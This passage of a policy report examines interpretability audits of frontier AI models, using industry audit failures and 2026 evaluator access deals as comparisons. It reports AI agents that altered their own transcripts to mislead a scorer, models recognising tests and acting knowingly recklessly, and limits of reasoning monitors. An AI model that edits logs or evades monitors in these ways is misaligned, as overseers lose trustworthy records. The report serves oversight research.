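Henry, who builds probes and so has an interest in the subject, searched METR's 91-page report on the incident and found no use of the words "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic", and reports the same for OpenAI's own 51 pages. A word search could miss analysis of the model's internals described in other terms, such as "probing". But Henry also quotes METR as writing that it could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. Without access to that model, the investigators could not have examined how it processed the events.

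Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. According to Henry, they relied on about 1,300 transcripts, the agents' written reasoning and a message board. The agents had researched how to edit or delete their own transcripts because they believed a scorer would read them. METR found small, successful alterations in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and could not rule out that it had missed more skilful ones.

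Independent evidence about the agents' reasoning would have been especially useful here. A developer can obtain it without recording every activation during an incident, by keeping the model's weights, the exact inputs and outputs, and the software settings. It can then run the text through the model again and recompute most of the activations. Altered transcripts would weaken this method because the recomputed activations would correspond to the altered text, so a secure copy of the original logs is as important as the weights.

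OpenAI also had simpler problems to fix. It said that the system it now uses to monitor written reasoning, which was not running at the time, would have caught the early activity more than a day before the breach. Such monitors can fail, as the Mythos 5 case shows. But if the autoencoder results from Anthropic's investigation are typical, examining the activations of OpenAI's agents might have added only weak evidence about their intentions.

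An investigator who could not examine a model's internals should say so in the report, because readers might otherwise assume that someone looked and found nothing.

### Two laboratories change direction

The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both moved away from trying to explain whole models. Google DeepMind's team announced its change in December 2025, when Nanda and seven colleagues published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They wanted to work directly on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and to measure their progress with experiments.

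Nanda used the team's work on sparse autoencoders to explain the reasons. The team spent the first half of 2024 trying to improve scores on measures such as how well an autoencoder reconstructed a model's activations, and Nanda doubts that it learned much from this. It learned more from practical tasks. Simpler methods were better than the autoencoders at detecting known concepts, but the autoencoders were good at suggesting unexpected explanations for a model's behaviour.

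The team now looks for what it calls a proxy task, an objective test that researchers can run today and that tracks a more important goal, such as making models believe they are not being tested. Nanda also thought it plausible that someone would eventually catch a model doing something alarming, such as inserting a security flaw into monitoring code. Developers would then need to establish rigorously whether it had acted out of confusion or something worse. Anthropic's investigation of Mythos 5 closely fits that description.

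Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team had aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. It now focuses on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Recent incidents were one reason, because investigators often need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Lindsey also worries that written reasoning is becoming less informative. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, developers will need white-box monitors more, even imperfect ones.

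The team has found it more practical to translate activations into text than to fully explain a model's mechanisms, and Anthropic already uses such tools in some of its monitoring. But Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. This is well short of Amodei's goal for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027, although that deadline has not quite passed.

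These changes make interpretability more useful for finding faults and investigating them afterwards. They also make it harder to justify a broad claim that a model has no faults, because monitors and targeted tests can only show that particular searches found nothing.

### Does candour count against the ritual thesis?

Anthropic's publications do not fit very well with Meyer and Rowan's prediction that organisations would avoid collecting information that showed a gap between their official procedures and their actual work. After its first search missed an incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, then published the fourth case and a correction of its earlier account. It also reported that its audits had not revealed the problem in advance and that its interpretability results were weak. A company trying only to look safe would have had little reason to publish all this.

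This candour is therefore some evidence that the researchers are trying to learn from their work, but weaker evidence that the work affects decisions. Researchers can be open about a tool's limits in a technical post while executives, officials or customers rely on a shorter summary. Much of the openness also came after incidents that had already harmed outside companies and that Anthropic had to explain somehow.

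Anthropic also decides which findings to publish. Readers can't tell how many it leaves out, so the published record may make its interpretability work look more useful or more alarming than it usually is. One developer's openness is also weak evidence about companies that publish less. If Henry's reading is right, the Hugging Face reports contain no internal evidence.

Using white-box methods, Anthropic found awareness of tests in Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5.2 and signs of knowing recklessness in Mythos 5. It disclosed these findings and released the models. These cases suggest that Anthropic has not so far fit the usual picture of a compliance ritual, in which a developer always reports that its model is clean. Each release could have been the right decision, since a model can have a known fault and still be safe enough to use, but none of these cases shows an internal finding stopping or delaying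 a release.

A developer could make its use of interpretability easier to judge by stating before an audit which findings would change its plans. For Mythos 5, Anthropic could have stated that it would test for another month in realistic environments if it found any sign that the model knew its reckless actions were wrong. Outsiders could then have checked whether Anthropic did the extra testing, even without access to the model's activations.

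## What audits in other industries did and failed to do

Developers have used interpretability in release decisions for only a few years, so nobody knows what will happen once regulators and customers depend on interpretability reports. Other industries have relied on outside checks for decades. The best-documented cases are disasters, because public inquiries follow failures. These cases can show how a dangerous product gets the same certificate as a safe one, but not how often audits fail.

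Writers on AI policy call this worry "audit washing". In *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024) distinguish audits by a developer's own staff, by contractors the developer hires, and by outsiders with no contract. They warn that hired auditors risk audit washing because they may cater to their clients. Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu (2022) were also concerned that a badly designed audit could give false assurance. That broader meaning fits the record better, since some of the worst failures did not require an auditor who catered to the client.

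### Breast implants with the wrong gel

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold around a million substandard breast implants between 2001 and 2010, according to Implant-Register's *Testing company to pay more than ten million euros* (2024). PIP needed a CE mark to sell them in the EU, and it chose the German company TÜV Rheinland to do the required assessment. TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's quality-management system and its design file, which specified a silicone gel from the supplier Nusil. TÜV Rheinland never tested the implants themselves, and EU law did not require it to, according to its own *PIP breast implants* (2023).

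TÜV Rheinland first approved PIP's quality system in 1997. In October 2002, PIP began filling implants with an unauthorised gel. TÜV Rheinland renewed its approval in March 2004 and December 2007, and issued design certificates in March 2004 and May 2009. PIP therefore got the same result before and after it changed the gel, which meets this report's definition of a compliance ritual, whatever the auditors intended. The French health products agency discovered the substitution during a two-day inspection in March 2010.

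PIP had time to prepare for its auditors. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017) lists eight visits by TÜV Rheinland from 1998 to 2008, all announced in advance, though TÜV Rheinland counted 13 audits in a French case. According to the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by France's highest civil court, employees hid the unauthorised gel only when they learned that an audit was coming. PIP also deleted purchases of that gel from its computer records, but it did not invent purchases of the authorised gel, Nusil. Its records therefore showed no Nusil purchases in 2004, when it made about 20,000 implants that were supposed to contain Nusil.

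The German case that reached the EU court assumed that TÜV Rheinland had never inspected PIP's business records, but the French courts found that its auditors had checked the purchasing department at audits between 2004 and 2009. If the French courts are right, the auditors had opened the files that contained the evidence, but nobody compared the purchases with the number of implants. Asking Nusil how much gel it had delivered would also have exposed the problem.

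TÜV Rheinland replied that this looks simple only in hindsight. It said an auditor would have had to pick out one gel among many raw materials, including seven other silicone gels from the same supplier, and allow for stocks and cancelled orders. It argued that nobody does this without a reason for suspicion, and that the implants gave none, because their reported rupture rate from 2002 to 2007 was around 0.04%, about average for the industry. If this account is right, it is worrying, because years of rupture data did not expose a bad certificate.

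In the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), a second ruling from the same day, the court considered other warnings, including large and recurring problems that the auditors had recorded in PIP's sterilisation process and its handling of complaints. The auditors played these problems down and recommended keeping the certification, while TÜV Rheinland's French subsidiary grew closer to PIP. The court also held that the CE mark inspires trust among users, including those outside the EU.

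Courts disagree about whether TÜV Rheinland was at fault. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the German case, *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017), explains that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, but had to act on evidence that a device might break the rules. German courts dismissed the claims in more than 240 decisions, and courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain also rejected claims. In France, the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021) reports provisional awards of €3,000 each to 13,456 women, or about €40 million. France's highest court upheld the finding of negligence in 2023 but sent the damages back to another court because the appeal judges had contradicted themselves about when the failures began. In January 2024, a court ordered TÜV Rheinland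 to pay more than €10 million to 605 claimants. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, cite two further French rulings from 2024 on the certifier's liability.

The German outcome may matter more for AI than the French one, because it suggests that an auditor can meet every legal requirement and still certify a fraud for years.

### Triple-A ratings before 2008

Before the financial crisis, banks bundled thousands of home loans into securities and paid agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) to rate them. A triple-A rating meant the agency thought investors were extremely unlikely to lose money. Pension funds, banks and local governments relied on these ratings, and many financial rules required or encouraged them to.

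The credit rating agencies estimated losses with statistical models, using loan data that the banks supplied. In 2008, staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission reported that the agencies had not verified those data. Most investors couldn't examine the individual loans. The estimates also depended heavily on technical assumptions, such as how many borrowers would default together if house prices fell nationwide.

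The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found in 2011 that Moody's had given its top rating, triple-A, to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities from 2000 to 2007. Moody's later downgraded 83% of those it had rated triple-A in 2006. It did not have a model built specifically for subprime loans, which go to riskier borrowers, until late 2006, after it had already rated almost 19,000 subprime securities.

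Analysts' adjustments to the models' results were also a problem. The economists John Griffin and Dragon Yongjun Tang examined 916 collateralised debt obligations, which repackage other securities or loans. They found that a leading rating agency had often approved a larger triple-A portion than its own main model supported, and that the securities with the largest adjustments later suffered worse downgrades. A buyer who checked every equation in the model would have missed this, because analysts applied their judgment afterwards.

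S&P agreed in 2015 to pay $1.375 billion to settle claims by the US Justice Department and a group of states, and Moody's agreed to pay about $864 million in 2017. Neither settlement was a court finding, but an Australian court ruled against S&P in 2012, and an appeal court upheld the ruling in 2014. Local councils had lost most of the money they put into complex triple-A notes, which were based on corporate debt rather than mortgages. S&P had accepted a crucial figure for market volatility from the bank that created the notes without calculating it independently.

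The credit ratings resemble an interpretability report more closely than the other cases do. They were technical forecasts about a rare event, and the people who relied on them could not practically repeat the work. The agencies also used the same letters for new securities as for ordinary company bonds, whose defaults they had tracked for decades, so the new ratings looked as well tested as the old ones. A claim that analysts found no deceptive mechanism in a new model could similarly look well tested because researchers have thoroughly tested circuits in GPT-2 small.

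### Hiring software in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 is the closest precedent in AI. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer that uses certain automated tools to hire or promote people in the city must commission an independent bias audit every year, post the results online and notify applicants.

The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. For example, if it selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the impact ratio for women is 0.75. US regulators traditionally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can comply even if it publishes a very low ratio.

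In *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright and colleagues, 155 students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers in autumn 2023. They searched as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent other kinds of work.

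These low numbers do not prove that employers broke the law, because the rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies could buy identical software and only one would need an audit, depending on how each described its hiring process. Each employer decides whether its tool is covered, and there is no formal way to challenge that decision. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

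Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that someone who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is hiding one, never commissioned one or has no tool to audit. In an invented example, 300 of 1,000 employers use a covered tool, and 100 of those tools are biased. If only 50 employers post an audit, all for unbiased tools, the chance that an employer without a posted audit uses a biased tool is 10.5%, compared with 10% for employers in general. When a rule's scope is unclear, an applicant can therefore learn almost nothing from the absence of an audit. If all 300 had to post, an applicant who found no audit would know that the employer had no covered tool.

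The published audits reported suspiciously good results. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, although auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools, perhaps most, fail that test. Several auditors also said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer in the sample had removed an audit with low ratios before the study began. A lawyer might well recommend withholding a bad audit, because the maximum fine is about $547,500 a year, while a published sign of bias could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case. Wright and colleagues stress that their data are consistent with employers withholding unfavorable audits but can't prove it.

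The city has done little to find the missing audits. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) recounts that the state comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025. According to the comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the city had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI, which is when applicants most need help. AI Audits USA, a website about these audits, reports that the city found one problem among 32 companies, while the comptroller's team found at least 17 possible problems among the same companies. Even if only half of those were real violations, the city missed most of them.

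The law has produced some useful information. Metaxa and colleagues (2025) found 116 published audits from its first 16 months, and one employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. But a law that required interpretability evidence "where relevant" would give AI developers much the same discretion.

### Rana Plaza and the Bangladesh Accord

On 24 April 2013, an eight-storey building called Rana Plaza collapsed near Dhaka, Bangladesh, killing more than 1,100 people. Most of them worked in the garment factories on its upper floors. At least two of those factories had undergone social audits, which retailers use to check matters such as wages, working hours and child labour. TÜV Rheinland carried out one of these audits in 2012.

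The social audits did not assess whether the building could carry its load. The owner had added floors without proper permission, and the factories ran heavy machinery and generators on them. Large cracks appeared the day before the collapse. A bank and shops on the lower floors closed, but factory managers ordered employees back to work.

Retailers had used the audits as evidence that they were buying from acceptable factories. When survivors and victims' relatives sued the Canadian retailer Loblaw and its auditor, Bureau Veritas, courts in Ontario dismissed the case. Bureau Veritas had been hired to examine working conditions, not to inspect the building's structure. Nobody had to deceive these auditors, as PIP had deceived its own, because their instructions left out the most important question.

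Within weeks, clothing brands and trade unions agreed on a very different system, the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. More than 200 brands eventually signed it, and it covered about 1,600 factories. Independent engineers inspected the factories for structural, fire and electrical hazards, and the Accord published each factory's results with a repair schedule. Brands had to make sure that factories could afford the repairs, and stop buying from any that refused to make them. The agreement was legally binding, so unions could take a brand to arbitration. They did this twice, and one of the brands settled in 2018 for $2.3 million.

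The inspections found tens of thousands of hazards. By the end of the first agreement in 2018, factories had fixed about 85% of those found in the initial round. These repairs are much better evidence than a rising pass rate, because a new fire door or a strengthened column protects people whatever the inspector writes. They don't show how many lives the Accord saved, because major collapses are rare, and Bangladesh's government and a separate group of mostly North American brands were also inspecting factories at the time.

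The Accord's scope also had gaps. In July 2017, a boiler exploded at Multifabs, a factory that Accord engineers had inspected, and killed more than ten people. The engineers were competent and had good incentives, but they had not checked boilers because the Accord did not add them to its programme until later.

### Inspections with a measured effect

Randomised inspections provide stronger evidence that routine checking can work. California's workplace safety regulator randomly chose some companies in hazardous industries to inspect. In 2012, David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not selected. Injuries fell by 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries fell by 26% more. The researchers found no sign that companies lost jobs or sales as a result.

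In 2007, the economist Benjamin Olken published a similar experiment on more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. Some villages learned that government auditors would examine their project, while the others faced the usual chance of about 4%. To measure theft, engineers dug samples from the finished roads, estimated what the materials and labour should have cost, and compared this with what the village claimed to have spent. Guaranteeing an audit reduced the share of spending that went missing by about eight percentage points. The engineers' method closely resembles comparing what PIP bought with what it made, which would have exposed the company.

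One study measured injuries and the other measured missing materials, rather than the auditor's opinion. There seems to be no equivalent study of interpretability. A developer could run one by applying white-box analysis to a random half of the candidate models it trains internally, then counting the serious faults that other methods later find in each half. Few companies train enough large models for this, but it might be possible with small models.

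### Which of these features interpretability reports share

The cases differ in many ways, so no single feature explains why some checks worked. But several features recur, and interpretability reports have only some of them.

| Feature of the more useful checks | Evidence from other industries | Interpretability reports today |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors examine the thing that could cause harm | Engineers examined buildings and roads, while PIP's auditors examined its procedures and records | Developers' own teams do this, but outside reviewers often see only written findings |
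| The inspection covers the main danger | Social audits left out Rana Plaza's structure | The developer usually chooses what to examine |
| Nobody can prepare for the inspection | PIP hid its gel before announced visits | A company can't easily disguise a model's weights overnight, but models often recognise tests |
| Inspectors compare independent evidence | Gel purchases and road samples could expose a false account | Some analysts compare activations with behaviour, but often the developer supplies both |
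| Bad results become public | The Accord published results for each factory, while New York employers could withhold theirs | Developers decide what to publish |
| Bad results lead to action | The Accord could force brands to act | No published case shows an internal finding delaying a release |
| The inspected party can't opt out | New York employers decide whether the law covers them | Nearly all interpretability work is voluntary |

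The first feature is an advantage for interpretability. A team with the weights studies the object itself, as the Accord's engineers did. But most outsiders are closer to PIP's auditors, because they read documents the company has prepared. METR's two reviews of Anthropic's August report show that this limit comes from the terms of a review rather than from the technology.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them. They can rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level. The two highest levels are not yet feasible, and the best current practice reaches only the lowest. By this standard, no AI audit available today could rule out a fraud like PIP's. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to choose their own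 measures and criteria, which would help avoid the narrow scope that made the Rana Plaza audits useless.

Surprise visits are harder to apply to AI. They would have worked on PIP because its employees needed warning to move the gel. With AI, both the company and the model can behave differently under inspection. An unannounced audit might surprise the company, but the model could still recognise the test from its wording. Steering a model away from such recognition, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, may be the closest equivalent to a surprise visit for the model.

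The table leaves out who pays the auditor, a problem that the rating agencies made notorious and that an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested directly. Who pays can't fully explain why some audits fail and others work. The brands whose suppliers the Accord inspected also funded it, but they shared control of it with unions and couldn't replace an engineer who found too many defects.

### Where the comparison breaks down

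Building inspectors and accountants can usually say what a correct result would be. An engineer can calculate the load on a column, measure the strength of the concrete and compare both with a building code. An accountant can ask a bank whether the money exists. Competent professionals sometimes disagree, but not usually about basic facts. By contrast, published interpretability methods often give conflicting results even on GPT-2 small, and researchers have no agreed test for showing that a large model has no hidden objective.

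This weakens the case for copying the Accord. Its binding terms worked because engineers could already recognise most of the hazards they inspected for. A rule that forced developers to act on every interpretability result could make them spend months on false alarms. Letting them release any model with a clean result would be worse. Brundage and colleagues warn that AI auditing more generally could become "a checkbox exercise", which is more likely if a government sets the required checks before anyone knows which ones matter.

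Settled standards are not enough either. In the French litigation, TÜV Rheinland defended its work by citing international standards under which auditors sample documents, questions and production batches. Auditors could follow those standards for examining a quality system without finding out whether the company was putting the approved gel in its implants. A future standard for interpretability would have the same weakness if it only prescribed a method.

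AI models also change much faster than buildings. A developer can retrain a model, connect it to new tools or change its instructions in an afternoon. PIP's first design certificate was valid for five years, during which the company kept using a gel the certificate did not cover. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and that it should expire automatically when its assumptions no longer hold. An interpretability report would at least need to identify the exact model version and the conditions it covers.

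Interpretability has one advantage over these other audits, which is that AI researchers can test auditors on planted faults before anyone relies on their reports. Nobody can put up 60 office blocks with hidden structural faults to see how many an inspector finds, and the rating agencies couldn't rerun the housing market with falling prices. Even an imperfect test of this kind would have given investors more information about the reliability of the new mortgage ratings than the letter grades did.

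## Who commissions interpretability work, and what they gain

Most interpretability work on leading commercial models happens inside the companies that sell them. The same company usually picks the question, employs the analysts, decides whether to publish the answer and earns money from releasing the model. There are good practical reasons for this arrangement, and it has produced unfavourable findings, including Anthropic's evidence that Claude Mythos 5 represented its reckless actions as wrong. But it also gives the company many chances to omit a bad result.

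### Why developers do the work themselves

An in-house team can examine a model's weights, its training data and the versions saved during training, and can start long before an outsider would have a contract. Developers also employ many of the people who are best at this work and can give them the computing power they need.

Developers also cite confidentiality. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive.

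Developers also need to find faults for their own benefit. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents. A company would much rather learn of a fault before it causes an incident, so an in-house analyst who raises a real alarm early helps the company, though the alarm becomes less welcome as the release date approaches.

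The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, describes internal teams assessing a model's dangerous capabilities, then the safeguards against them. Outside assessors can support both stages by confirming claims, adding independence or supplying missing expertise. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* also describes outside evaluations as a supplement to the company's own. These are sound reasons for developers to employ interpretability teams, but they don't justify letting a developer also decide which results the public sees.

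### What each party stands to gain

Some developers also work with outside firms. Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, agreed in November 2026 to place researchers at OpenAI and analyse the internals of its models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of the project, which names OpenAI's own researchers as the main audience, although Goodfire will also publish findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and cites a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion but that Goodfire turned it down. Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor, invested in Goodfire in 2025. A regulator that hired Goodfire to check either developer would have to take these ties into account, though they don't show that Goodfire would soften a finding, and a company that sells fault-finding tools has a strong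 reason to find faults.

Nonprofit evaluators that don't depend on developers for money can still depend on them for access. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR takes no payment for its risk assessments. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to their models and an allowance for running them, which METR also uses for its own research and engineering. An evaluator in this position could lose that access and allowance if it offends a developer.

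| Who does the work | Who usually pays | Who controls publication | Gain from a reassuring result | Gain from an alarming result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | The developer | The developer | An easier release | A chance to fix the fault before it causes harm |
| Contracted firm | Its clients and investors | The developer and the firm, by contract | Repeat business | Proof that its tools work |
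| Nonprofit evaluator | Mostly donors | The evaluator, within its access agreement | Good relations with the developer | A reputation for independence |
| Government institute | Taxpayers | The institute, within its access agreement | Support for a policy of attracting AI companies | Early warning, and a stronger case for its budget |
| Academics | Universities and grant-makers | The researchers, if the model is open | Little, unless the method is new | A publication that people notice |

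The last two columns are inferences from each party's position, and there seems to be no study of how strongly these gains affect results. They can also bias results towards alarm, since an evaluator whose donors worry about AI may get more attention and money for a warning than for a clean result. Academics have the most freedom to publish, but they mostly study open models, so their work rarely bears directly on the release of a commercial one.

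### Choosing among honest analyses

A company that can choose which analysis to file can get a favorable result without influencing any analyst. If five independent analyses each have a 50% chance of missing a real fault, the chance that at least one misses it is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. The company can then file an analysis that reports no fault, even though every statement in it may be true.

The table below uses the earlier 10% starting risk and 1% false alarm rate to show how much depends on what readers know about the other analyses.

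| What readers know | Chance the model is unsafe |
|---|---|
| The company ran five analyses and filed a clean one | 9.7% |
| The company ran one analysis, which was clean | 5% |
| All five were clean | 0.4% |
| Four were clean and one raised an alarm | 27% |
| Three were clean and two raised alarms | 97% |

In the last case, the company has three clean analyses to choose from. A reader who saw one of them and believed it was the only analysis would estimate the risk at 5%, when the full record implies 97%.

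Real analyses are less independent than this. If all five used the same tool and missed the same faults, the company would gain nothing by choosing among them, and readers would learn no more from seeing all five than from seeing one. False alarms can also have a common cause, as in the sandbagging game, where harmless quirks set off the deception probe. Two alarms would therefore usually be weaker evidence than the table suggests.

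This kind of selection can happen without anyone intending it. An analyst who gets an alarm may reasonably suspect the probe, adjust it and run it again. If the second result is clean, the analyst stops. Few people look as hard for errors in a result they were hoping for. Mahale's study of GPT-2 small showed that there are thousands of defensible alternatives to try.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

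The best evidence on what happens when companies stop choosing and paying their own auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. A 1996 court order there required plants with high pollution potential to commission a yearly environmental audit. Auditors had to visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and send a report to the state regulator.

The rules already required audit teams to be recertified every two years, barred an audit firm from examining the same plant for more than three years in a row, and allowed the regulator to decertify auditors who filed false reports. But each plant still hired and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so auditors were probably skipping many of the measurements.

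In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report that regulators, auditors and plants all agreed before the study that the audit system produced unreliable information. The regulator considered the audits useless for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality, which made them close to a compliance ritual.

The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 of the plants for new rules, which applied to the audits for 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules changed four things:

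- The researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor, which the plant had to use.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

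Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had engineers repeat readings at some of the plants under the old rules, without using the results to judge those auditors, which let them compare the two systems. Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of these false readings were just below it. Auditors under the new rules were 23 percentage points (80%) less likely to make such a false report.

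Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time. These firms still reported higher pollution at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones, so the improvement didn't come just from attracting more honest auditors.

The researchers also measured pollution at plants in both groups about six months after the last audits. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules. The reductions were concentrated among the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from an accurate report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

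Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. Weaker, non-experimental evidence suggests that paying for accuracy helped by itself. The reform did not make plants more likely to file an audit, and roughly 30% filed none in a given year. The researchers also caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries. Even so, experience under the old rules shows that rotating auditors and threatening to decertify them can fail when the audited company still hires them.

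### What AI auditing could copy

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy. Developers could pay into a fund that pays auditors a fixed fee regardless of their findings. Guaranteed access to models would matter more to nonprofits that already work without payment, because developers may still be able to refuse it.

Random assignment would be harder because only a few organisations could analyse the internals of a leading commercial model, whereas forty-two audit firms took part in the first year of the Gujarat experiment. A public body could still exclude auditors with conflicts of interest and assign one from the short list that remained. A list of three would leave little room for randomness, but the developer would no longer choose its own auditor.

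Back-checks would need the most adaptation, because a second interpretability team with the same tools may miss the same fault, whereas an engineer who repeats a pollution reading gets a good estimate of the true level. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative from the economist David Rahman, in which whoever commissions the checks randomly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. They considered back-checks a good substitute for this in their study. In AI auditing, a regulator could use Rahman's method directly by adding models with planted faults to an auditor's normal workload.

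The regulator could then pay auditors according to how many planted faults they found and how rarely they raised false alarms. Auditors might specialize in the kinds of fault the regulator knows how to plant, so the regulator would have to keep inventing new kinds.

None of this would guarantee safer models. The dirtiest plants in Gujarat had a reason to cut pollution because the regulator could fine them or shut them down. An AI developer would need to expect similar consequences from a bad interpretability result, but so far the main consequences are those the developer chooses.

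### The access agreements of late 2026

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced it was giving a METR team "employee-like access". Сизов (2026) quotes the terms in a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, although it could with an earlier METR review. It can still require redactions in narrow categories it defined in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

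The most important redaction category for interpretability is model architectures, because a developer could plausibly use it to redact much of a circuit report. METR could tell readers about the redactions, but readers would have to take METR's word for what the evidence showed.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks after the announcement, shows how much redaction can remove. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this assessment, a broader right than the October terms gave it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up their own work. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions and list important evidence that it could not discuss. It also disagreed publicly with Anthropic about the early warning threshold.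 Redactions therefore don't necessarily stop an evaluator from criticising a company, but they make it much harder for anyone else to judge who is right.

Redactions don't always matter this much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, reported that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what it noted.

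In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access for outside evaluators. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, names four organisations that will work inside the company. Their terms are narrower than METR's at Anthropic.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams | No veto, but redactions in set categories |
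| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records | Redaction of confidential information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems | Redactions, and limits on using what employees say |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | A handful of models, their written reasoning and past transcripts | Redactions, and no results on internal-only models |
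| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals, to help monitor and debug training | Embedded interpretability researchers | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Goodfire's project is the only one of the five that is explicitly about interpretability, and it least resembles an independent audit. The other assessors may examine activations where their access allows, but the published descriptions focus on behaviour, training records and written reasoning. The public could therefore learn a lot about OpenAI's safety work from these agreements without getting an independent check of its interpretability claims.

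The terms include some good protections. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which six staff will carry out over four months. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says it takes no payment and will report which requests for access OpenAI refused. It will also give its unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people with authority over the company will hear about anything serious it finds in an unreleased model, even though the public won't.

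OpenAI keeps control in other ways. Transluce staff need its approval to take part, and it can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is reasonable for people who will see trade secrets, but it also lets OpenAI reject an assessor, a power the Gujarat reform took away from the plants. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

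OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports this as one of seven principles. The delay makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but less so for evidence that a model already in use is deceptive, because customers may want to stop using the model before it is fixed.

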